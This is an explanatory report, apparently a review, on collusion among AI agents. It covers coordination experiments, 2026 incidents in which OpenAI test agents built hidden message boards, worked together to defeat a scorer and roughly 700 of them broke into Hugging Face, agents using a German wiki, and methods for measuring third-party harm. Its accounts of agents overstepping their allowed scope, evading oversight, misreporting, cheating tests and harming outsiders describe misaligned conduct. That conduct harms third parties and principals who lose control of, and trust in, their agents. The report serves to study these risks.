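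In one kitchen, programs trained by conventional self-play scored 172 with their usual partner and 36 with a stranger. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. More capable models wrote programs that coordinated better. The models knew their programs had to work with strangers and could test them beforehand, so the result doesn't show that they would coordinate against their instructions. It does suggest that copies of a very capable model would have little trouble coordinating if they were willing to break those instructions.

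### Groups that mix models

Copies of different models meet less often because different titles stand out to them. Qwen3-8B's favourite title was the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", which Gemma never used. Two Qwen copies chose the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64% of the time, but one of each matched only about 5% of the time. In a large group that is half Qwen and half Gemma, two random copies therefore match with probability

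¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.054 + ¼ × 0.64 ≈ 0.26

compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models in separate groups.

Tan and colleagues tried 11 mixtures of these two models, and all of them colluded less than the weighted average of the two models alone. With equal numbers of each model, the difference was 15 percentage points in groups of 4, 11 in groups of 8 and 6 in groups of 16. Each model's copies behaved much like a smaller group of their own.

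A mixed group of eight Qwen copies and eight Gemma copies still colluded in 60% of chances, slightly more than 16 Qwen copies did. Mixing also seems to help less as groups grow, because each half is then large enough to collude well on its own. If 64 copies of each model behaved like two separate groups, they would collude in about 84% of chances, compared with an average of 90% for 128 copies of either model. Lee's markets also gave little evidence that mixing models reliably prevents collusion.

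Mixing different models is not a reliable remedy for overcrowding either. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models were better at choosing different answers. But *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that greater model diversity makes overload worse when a shared resource is scarce.

### How far the quiz resembles real work

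The exact collusion rates are probably a poor guide to other settings. Putting one answer instead of two in each copy's notes, with the number of holders unchanged, raised Qwen3-8B's rate by 9 to 18 percentage points and lowered Gemma's. With the rule in force, 16 copies of Qwen3-32B colluded in 3% of opportunities when run on rented processors and 9% when run through a hosting service at lower numerical precision.

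All the main runs also used the same prompt, which makes cheating easy to think of because it describes the wiki and asks every copy in every round whether it wants to write or read. An agent doing ordinary work would have to come up with the idea by itself. But real wikis have search functions and lists of recent changes, so agents that did have the idea could find one another much more easily.

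When the rule was in force, Tan and colleagues tested groups of more than 16 copies only with models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and they turned off reasoning in the Qwen models. Nobody knows how strongly precedent would affect large groups of the most capable models. The effect could be stronger, because larger models learn faster from examples in their context.

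### When a group's preference differs from its members'

Group size can also change what copies agree on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and none has an incentive to bring the whole group into agreement.

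The groups nearly always settled on one word, but their members' initial preferences did not reliably predict which one. Some groups exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. Others strongly favoured one word even though their members had no initial preference, and some settled on the word that their members had initially favoured less. Agents running four different models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

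A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance evens out and the outcome depends on how the model responds to its recent encounters. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and essentially every time in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

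Flint and colleagues obtained these results mostly by simulation. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They also prompted the model to predict what a player would do rather than to act as the player. The researchers expected biases for the words they used, and no outsider lost anything when a group settled on one of them.

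The results still suggest caution about testing models in pairs. Llama agents reversed their initial preference between two words only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have predicted the wrong word for those groups. Pairs predicted group behavior better in the quiz, probably because copies there choose their first title before seeing anything from the others. In the naming game, every encounter after the first builds on earlier ones, so precedent can affect choices almost immediately.

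## The 2026 incidents in which isolated agents organised themselves

In the quiz, the instructions described the wiki to every copy, but in 2026 real agents found places to meet on their own. In the largest case, hundreds of the agents that OpenAI was testing in July attacked Hugging Face. In May and June, other agents traded test answers on a German-language wiki, and copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs.

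Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning in the July case comes from Wijk and colleagues. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on 26 August.

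### From a request for help to a division of labour

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. But some tasks are impossible, because the flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues note that the benchmark's developers did not intend this, and it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

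OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own isolated environment. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and agents had turned it into a message board once before, in May, during an unrelated training run. An agent that needed a missing file had left a note asking others to upload it, and other agents found the note and added their own. Staff found the board after a security alert on 27 June, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Heavy agent traffic took the service down on 4 July, and OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the service. Tests resumed on 7 July.

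By the next day, the agents had new boards. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the busiest one. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed other agents using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

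Within hours, the group had a general way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Most of the group's later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI had not implemented.

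About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task arrived with a much larger compute budget. The founder chose it as a successor and sent it a file of notes, and it became the group's main coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Only 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had ever received work that originated with the coordinator, so the group did not depend on a single leader.

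The agents also developed rules for working together. They could name an owner for a shared resource, put it on hold or veto a plan. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. Some agents set up personal mailboxes, and at least two of them seem to have had the idea independently. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically.

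These rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when no reply came. Another found that someone had changed shared files during its hold.

### Agents that risked their own task

Agents could get some of the information the group wanted only by giving something up. For example, scoring began after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so an agent that tried to report on scoring could help only later agents. It also risked failing its own task if the attempt went wrong. The coordinator told several agents to recruit volunteers for such experiments, preferably agents with little budget left.

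One early volunteer promised to report back after a test that might end its run. Its transcript stops right after the test, and the others warned one another not to repeat the test. Another agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours. After a third agent told it that the results would save hundreds of others, it reasoned that fairness required it to keep its promise and apparently went ahead.

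Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their flag by improper means, which the agents called being "poisoned", and expected the scorer to reject them whatever they did. One of them still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agents also helped each other in ways that self-interest explains less well. Several ran an experiment even though they wrote that it would benefit their peers and not themselves. But the agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer prepared to do so itself, then called it off because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

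Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This means that agents too weak to do outsiders serious damage separately may be able to do it together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for stored records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. They exploited weaknesses in those systems and used login details that users had exposed online.

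On the morning of 11 July, after one agent showed that the approach worked, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. The board had 533 active agents in this period. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack, and new coordinators were assigning agents to separate parts of the attack. In total, about 700 agents took part.

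Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some external process ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received a new alert about suspicious activity in its own systems. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

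### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
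| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts, but OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions. The scorer seems the better explanation, since many agents were sure that their task had no solution and the group could already produce any flag. However, the investigators did not have time to check the model's labels closely. The motive matters because an agent trying to defeat the scoring system has reason to keep expanding its access, while one that wants a single answer can stop once it has it.

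The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered the work cheating. Agents often wrote that the user had authorised them to attack only the test target, and the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

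Agents rarely refused to take part or stopped one another, but ethical concerns did occasionally change what they did. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued to use stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When a third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had asked complied.

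A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

### What Hugging Face and others suffered

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. OpenAI adds that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and placed some private data in public repositories.

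Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps on its site. Much of the damage was the work needed to establish this and to respond to the incident. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which created work even for people whose data was never touched.

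The investigation was harder because commercial language models refused to help. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. Fortune reports that the models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly available model that it could run on its own machines.

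The agents also stored data in an account that belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI does not name, and took control of an application that someone was running on the cloud service Modal.

The agents also harmed OpenAI, their principal. They attacked its research systems, and their cheating undermined the test they were supposed to take. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the activity. The agents may have gained nothing, because many stopped running before they could submit an answer.

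### A German wiki as a message board

The second case became public on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were taking a web research test with web access that was supposed to be controlled. They found that they could edit public wikis and used one to work on the test together.

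The site was DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki about 25 years old. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June, they began to address one another and pool answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Some agents may have used several names, so the number of names is not a count of agents.

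Agents left the first message on OpenAI's internal board on 12 May, one day after the first attempt to edit the wikis. Agents with different tasks were trying similar things at almost the same time, so the July board is less likely to have been a freak event. The two groups also had a similar purpose, although the wiki agents mainly wanted answers and the July agents wanted to fool a scorer.

The agents made nearly 17,000 edits to the wiki, which had received only about 20 in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. At ten seconds per edit, the wiki's volunteers would need about 47 hours to check them all. Restoring an old copy of the site would be faster, but someone would have to notice the problem and have a clean copy. The agents also discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

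Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Hugging Face had security staff and could investigate within days, but a small volunteer site may have nobody watching. This probably made such sites more useful to the agents, since edits to a busy wiki would soon have attracted attention.

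*Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's or when it had learned of them, and complained that the researchers had not let it review their findings first. Three days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about the case for weeks.

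The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is part of the evidence that OpenAI was involved. About 98.5% of the edits also came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily, but Azure has many other customers, so this would be weak evidence on its own.

Agents also met on sites other than the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one new meeting place after another. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported at least a dozen within a week. Von Arx's group found credible traces on 23 further sites, and Von Arx warned that every estimate was incomplete.

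### Copies of Claude Mythos 5

Agents from another company have also coordinated when they were supposed to be separate. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. Anderson recounts that copies of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

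Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's, but it is evidence that the incidents weren't all due to one company's software or one unusual model. It also shows how a test run can leave behind something, such as an account or file, that later copies can find and use, even if the runs never overlap.

### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers that led agents away from their goal. Impossible tasks clearly mattered. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Part of this gap may be due to time, since an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck keeps exploring. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning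 budgets were more likely to join the board.

The research model had also learned in training that breaking the rules could earn a reward. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gained unauthorised access, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the model's training runs. Reward-seeking can therefore explain why agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why some helped others to their own disadvantage.

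Training to work in teams is a better explanation for that. OpenAI believes its models generalised from the official collaboration tool to improvised channels because collaboration had been useful in training. When it reviewed part of the research model's training, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The model's training also overlapped with the time the May board existed, so it may have learned something about that service as well as about teamwork in general.

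About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, so this fits the explanation that training produced the coordination, but it is weak evidence without knowing how many agents of each kind there were at the start. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, which was outside the agreed scope. Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably trains its models to act as subagents too. If such training produced the coordination in both companies' models, he finds the coordination less worrying than if agents had learned to recruit others as a general strategy for achieving goals.

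Agents may also have imitated one another. Participation jumped from 20% to over 90% after a breakthrough made the attack much more promising, so agents could have joined for that reason alone, though the jump is also consistent with imitation. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping peers or the group. Imitation probably mattered more as an excuse than as a motive, as in the remark that peers were "doing it". In the quiz modelled on the wiki case, some copies broke the rule more often after seeing that others had, which gives some independent support for imitation.

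Reduced safeguards partly explain why so little stopped the agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the software and instructions used in its products could reduce this rate more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI was evaluating its own products.

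However, missing hacking filters cannot explain the message boards, because the agent that left the first note in May was looking for a protein database and those on the wiki were apparently answering research questions. The most plausible explanation is that impossible or difficult tasks made agents look for outside help, training in teamwork made them treat strangers' messages as work they could join, and weak safeguards let the resulting collaboration grow. Testing this would require training similar models with and without each factor. Outsiders cannot even query the original research model, because OpenAI did not give the investigators access to it and said that its own researchers had no access either.

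### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Anderson argues that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. His clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and had other Claude agents carry them out. Each agent saw only a request that seemed acceptable, so relying on agents to refuse harmful requests did not protect the victims.

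The number of agents alone can have a similar effect. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would think of leaving a first note for others. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would see no such note about 90% of the time. But if the developer then started 20,000 agents in an environment with a shared service, about 20 would leave a note, and the rest would only have to find one. Tests of single agents also cannot show how a group will develop once it has a coordinator, recruiters and shared tools.

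Anderson's second concern is that copies of a model can misbehave together. The same situation led many of the July agents to the same misconduct at once, so they did not need the kind of bad goal that safety researchers have often worried a model might secretly pursue everywhere. A developer could therefore be right that its model has no hidden long-term plan and still face hundreds of copies acting against its wishes.

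He also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek help, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He grants that the July case gives only mixed evidence, because the group stayed focused on the unambitious goal of getting answers to its test. The findings of Wijk and colleagues, which appeared on the same day as his essay, suggest that the group's aims were somewhat broader. It wanted a general way to defeat the scorer, and some agents sought wider access simply because it might prove useful to others, though all of this still served the aim of passing a test.

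In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable, agents will increasingly find ways to communicate and form improvised collectives, which could make it easier for them to develop goals of their own. The number of sites found in September supports his claim about communication and collectives. His claim about goals remains a prediction, since neither the July group nor the agents on the wiki are known to have pursued anything beyond their tests.

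### Reasons not to read too much into the cases

The figure of over 90% covers only agents that were already active on the message board, and most of them had got there while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson similarly says that peer influence may have worked so well because these agents were already inclined to misbehave. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, as "tens of thousands" implies, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

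It is also unclear how far the agents saw the board as a conspiracy. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken assignments from other agents for legitimate instructions. The agents rarely tried to hide from people. The investigators found faked records in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small, obvious tests. A few agents did describe malicious uploads to Hugging Face in misleadingly bland terms.

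Cooperation may also have improved the agents' abilities less than the scale of the incident suggests. Anderson cites an experiment by Anthropic in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents using the same amount of computation. He thinks coordination helps more in a real attack, where one agent can build on another's discovery. The July case fits this view, since hundreds of agents used access that a single agent had found.

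The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that it made errors and often adopted the agents' perspective uncritically. They warn that its summaries may be too kind about the agents' motives or exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The basic facts are more certain, because the messages survive and both companies found traces of the same attack in their own systems.

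## How to measure the harm to third parties

A cartel's customers lose a little money on every purchase, while Hugging Face lost staff time and had to rebuild machines. To compare such harms, or to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, one needs a common measure. The usual one adds up what each outsider lost:

L = Σ [W_i(baseline) − W_i(observed)], over everyone i outside the group

W_i is the welfare of person or firm i, measured in money where possible, and the baseline is the situation without collusion. If L is positive, outsiders as a whole are worse off. One outsider's gain can cancel another's loss in this sum, so it helps to report gains and losses separately as well.

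The measured harm to third parties depends on who counts as part of the colluding group. When two pricing agents collude, the profit goes to the shops that own them. If the group includes only the agents, the shops are third parties, and their profit offsets part of the customers' loss. It makes more sense to include the shops in the group, because they keep the profit. But when agents approve each other's work without checking it, their principal should count as a third party, because the mistakes harm the principal.

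### What a cartel costs its customers

In the logit game with its standard values, consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond what they pay) is

CS = 0.25 × ln(1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j)/0.25))

per customer and round. The sum runs over the sellers, and the 1 stands for the option to buy nothing. The table applies the formula to two sellers and 1,000 customers, with prices in pounds.

| | Competitive price (1.473) | Monopoly price (1.925) | Change |
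|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | £715 | £327 | −£388 |
| Sellers' profit | £446 | £675 | +£229 |
| Total | £1,161 | £1,002 | −£159 |

At the monopoly price, 730 of the 1,000 customers still buy, compared with 943 under competition. Those 730 each pay about 45 pence more, which moves £330 from them to the sellers. The 213 who no longer buy lose £58 in total, and the sellers lose the £101 they would have earned from those sales. Nobody receives either amount, and together they make up the missing £159.

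In this game, higher prices transfer £330 from customers to sellers, but they also cause a loss of £159 that nobody gains. Sellers gain only 59 pence for every pound that customers lose. Some people object that higher prices only transfer money from customers to firms, whose shareholders may need it just as much, but this is true only of the £330.

The objection would be correct if the number of sales never changed. In the harsher market that Bichler and colleagues studied, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, the sellers' joint profit rises exactly in step with the market price, so a higher price only transfers money from customers to sellers. But L would still include the customers' full loss, because it covers only people outside the group.

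The collusion index is a poor substitute for this calculation. When two sellers both charge 2.31, the index is not far above 0, but 1,000 customers would lose about £601 a round, more than one and a half times what they would lose under a perfect cartel.

With four sellers, a perfect cartel would cost 1,000 customers £660 a round. The next table converts Lee's results for the last 50 rounds into the same units, again compared with competition.

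| Sellers | Customers lose | Sellers gain | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek | £159 | £113 | £46 |
| Four Claude | £521 | £380 | £141 |
| Four Gemini | £785 | £347 | £438 |
| Four GPT | £730 | −£71 | £801 |

As the GPT sellers show, a large loss to customers is no proof of collusion, at least if collusion requires the colluders to gain.

### The choice of baseline

Competition is only one possible baseline. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.80, the average price that patient agents reached in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. The prices in the second and third rows below are invented for illustration.

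| Baseline | Price in the baseline | Loss to 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | £291 |
| The same agents, obeying a rule against coordination | 1.60 | £173 |
| Human managers instead of agents | 1.70 | £84 |
| No agents, and no shops without them | None | −£424 |

The same price can therefore count as a loss of £291 or a gain of £424, depending on the baseline. Competition suits a regulator who wants to know how far the market falls short of a healthy one. The second baseline isolates the harm that the agents did by breaking the rule, and the third is useful to someone deciding whether shops should be allowed to use pricing agents. The last row makes any cartel look good, because buyers are better off with expensive coffee than with none. It is a sensible baseline only if the product would not exist without the agents.

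The right baseline for measuring harm depends on the case. In medicine, for example, *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) suggests comparing a drug with a placebo, but a negligent decision with standard clinical practice rather than with doing nothing. In a dispute, each side will prefer the baseline that favors it, so an investigator should choose one before seeing the results, or report several.

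### Simulations that count victims

Pricing experiments calculate customers' losses from a formula. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, instead counted victims in a simulated social network. They put ten agents with instructions to defraud people among 100 agents that played ordinary users. When fraudsters running DeepSeek-R1 could share information and plan in private, 41% of the users fell victim, compared with 17% when they could not.

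The number of victims attributed to collusion depends on the baseline. It is 41 compared with a network without fraudsters, and 24 compared with the same fraudsters working separately. The second figure better measures what coordination added, but it is uncertain, because results for another model, DeepSeek-V3, range from 11% to 18% across experiments with what seems to be the same basic setup.

The victims in this study were also language models, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, 11% of users played by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell victim, but only 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3 did. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many human users would fall victim. The comparison between fraudsters that coordinate and those that don't is more informative, because the users were the same in both cases.

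A rate can also fall while the harm grows. When Ren, Zheng and colleagues doubled the number of ordinary users from 100 to 200, the share of victims fell from 12% to 7.5%, but the number of victims rose from 12 to 15. With 500 users, the number was 7. The study also counts victims rather than the money they lost, so someone who loses £5 counts as much as someone who loses their savings.

Other simulations measure only how well the colluders did. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025) simulated 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones that spread misinformation or helped dishonest sellers in an online marketplace. When the malicious agents had no leader, their false posts got more likes and reposts, and their sellers made more sales and profit, than when a leader assigned the work.

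The ranking of the two kinds of group may well hold for harm too, but neither measure shows how large the harm is. Likes don't measure whether readers believed a post or acted on it, and a dishonest seller's profit is not the same as the buyers' loss. In one of the paper's examples, a seller charges 20 for cat litter that cost 8 to make, when litter of normal quality would cost 16 to make. The seller makes 12 on each sale, but the buyer's loss depends on how bad the litter is. An honest seller who would have sold good litter at the same price also loses a profit of 4, which the figures for the dishonest sellers don't include.

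### Losing options instead of money

Some victims lose no money but have fewer options than before. Suppose several firms' booking agents cooperate to reserve every convenient appointment at a clinic. A patient who takes a late slot pays the usual fee, so a measure based on prices would show no harm.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure such a loss with empowerment, a quantity from information theory. It is the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state of the world afterwards:

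E = I(actions; later state | current state)

Empowerment, E, roughly measures how much a person's choices determine what happens next. If someone is equally likely to choose any of four doors, and each leads to a different room, their empowerment is 2 bits. If someone else locks two of the doors and the person is equally likely to choose either of the others, it is 1 bit. If every door leads to the same room, it is 0. The bystander's loss is their total empowerment over time under a reference assistant, minus the total under the assistant being tested.

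In the experiments, an assistant helped a user on a grid of 25 squares while a bystander pursued a separate goal. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. Depending on its abilities and training goal, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the 100 layouts tested for each ability. How much bystanders lose depends strongly on what an assistant is trained to do. The highest rate came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, but the rate was only 27% when an assistant with the same abilities was trained to maximise the user's empowerment.

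Most of the other rates were between 31% and 61%. These rates are hard to interpret because the definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hindered them would score about 50%.

The baseline also matters, because the reference assistant moved at random. In one type of layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counted as disempowered even though it was no worse off than it would have been with no assistant.

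None of these experiments involved collusion, but the same calculation would work for a group. One would compare the bystander's empowerment when the agents cooperate and when they act separately. The result would be in bits, which can't be converted to pounds, and losing an option that the bystander would never have used may do no harm. It is therefore best to report the loss of options alongside the financial loss rather than add the two together.

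### Harm that averages hide

The sum L can be zero even though many people were badly hurt, because others gained as much. Richens and colleagues separate the two effects. Their formal account builds on an idea from philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the formula a compact form in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In words, it is

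harm = average of max(0, welfare in the baseline − observed welfare)

Benefit is the same with the two terms reversed, and the overall change in welfare is benefit minus harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, which is 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it. Its harm is therefore 10% and its benefit 40%, while the first treatment has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 30%.

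People may reasonably care more about harm than about an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues allow for this with a factor λ, called harm aversion, so that each unit of harm needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for it. If an agreement between agents gives some outsiders £6 and costs others £4, the benefit makes up for the harm when λ = 0, but not when λ exceeds 0.5. The formula does not determine λ, which is a moral choice.

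Nobody can observe the same person in both situations. A clinical trial would show only that recovery rose from 50% to 80%, so the treatment could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. The fraud simulation has the same limitation. It had 17 victims without coordination and 41 with it, so coordination may have created anywhere from 24 to 41 new victims. The number would be 41 only if all 17 original victims escaped when the agents coordinated. That is unlikely, because the same gullible users would probably fall for fraud in both conditions, but the totals alone don't rule it out. Researchers with a simulator could narrow the range by starting many runs from the same state.

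### Harm with many causes

When several agents cause harm together, comparing what happened with what would have happened without one of them can give absurd results. If any one of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had stayed out, the damage would have been almost the same, so each agent's contribution seems close to zero, even though the company's loss was not. The comparison has to be with what would have happened without the whole group, which measures the total harm but not each agent's share.

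The division matters a great deal in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), which simulated a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI agent that bought for consumers. The platform could rank products by quality or by what sellers paid, and the sellers could write descriptions that exploited the buying agent's biases. The platform and the sellers learned separately, without communicating. Compared with an honest market, consumer surplus fell by 37.1% when both learned and by 27.0% when only the platform did. When only the sellers learned, surplus rose by 9.6%, because good sellers could afford to promote themselves more and the platform still ranked products by quality.

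The two separate effects add up to a 17.4% fall, less than half the joint effect. The table shows three ways to divide the harm, in percentage points of consumer surplus.

| Method | Platform | Sellers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm when only this party learns | 27.0 | −9.6 | 17.4 |
| Harm avoided if this party alone did not learn | 46.7 | 10.1 | 56.8 |
| Average of the two (the Shapley value) | 36.85 | 0.25 | 37.1 |

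Only the Shapley value, a method from game theory, assigns shares that add up to the actual harm. It assigns almost none of the harm to the sellers, even though consumers would have kept another 10 points of surplus if the sellers had not joined in. This is because it also credits the sellers for the good they would have done on an honest platform, which a court might not find relevant.

The figures come from a simplified model in which the platform and sellers used Q-learning and the buying agent was a formula with biases based on measurements of language models. The baseline was an ideal market, but many real platforms already sell prominent positions, so the loss compared with present conditions would probably be smaller.

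The Shapley value requires an estimate of the harm that every possible subgroup would have done. With 700 agents, analysts could only sample these subgroups, and each sample would be another guess about events that never happened. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead includes a default level of welfare in the causal model and judges outcomes against it. This helps when a second agent would have done the same damage if the first had not, because the victim is still below the default even though removing either agent alone would change nothing.

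Any division also requires a record of who did what. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the original data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Existing classifications of harm are little help because they mostly assume a single model. *LLM Harms* (2025) calls for extending them to decisions that emerge from a network of models.

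### Losses and gains that nobody reports

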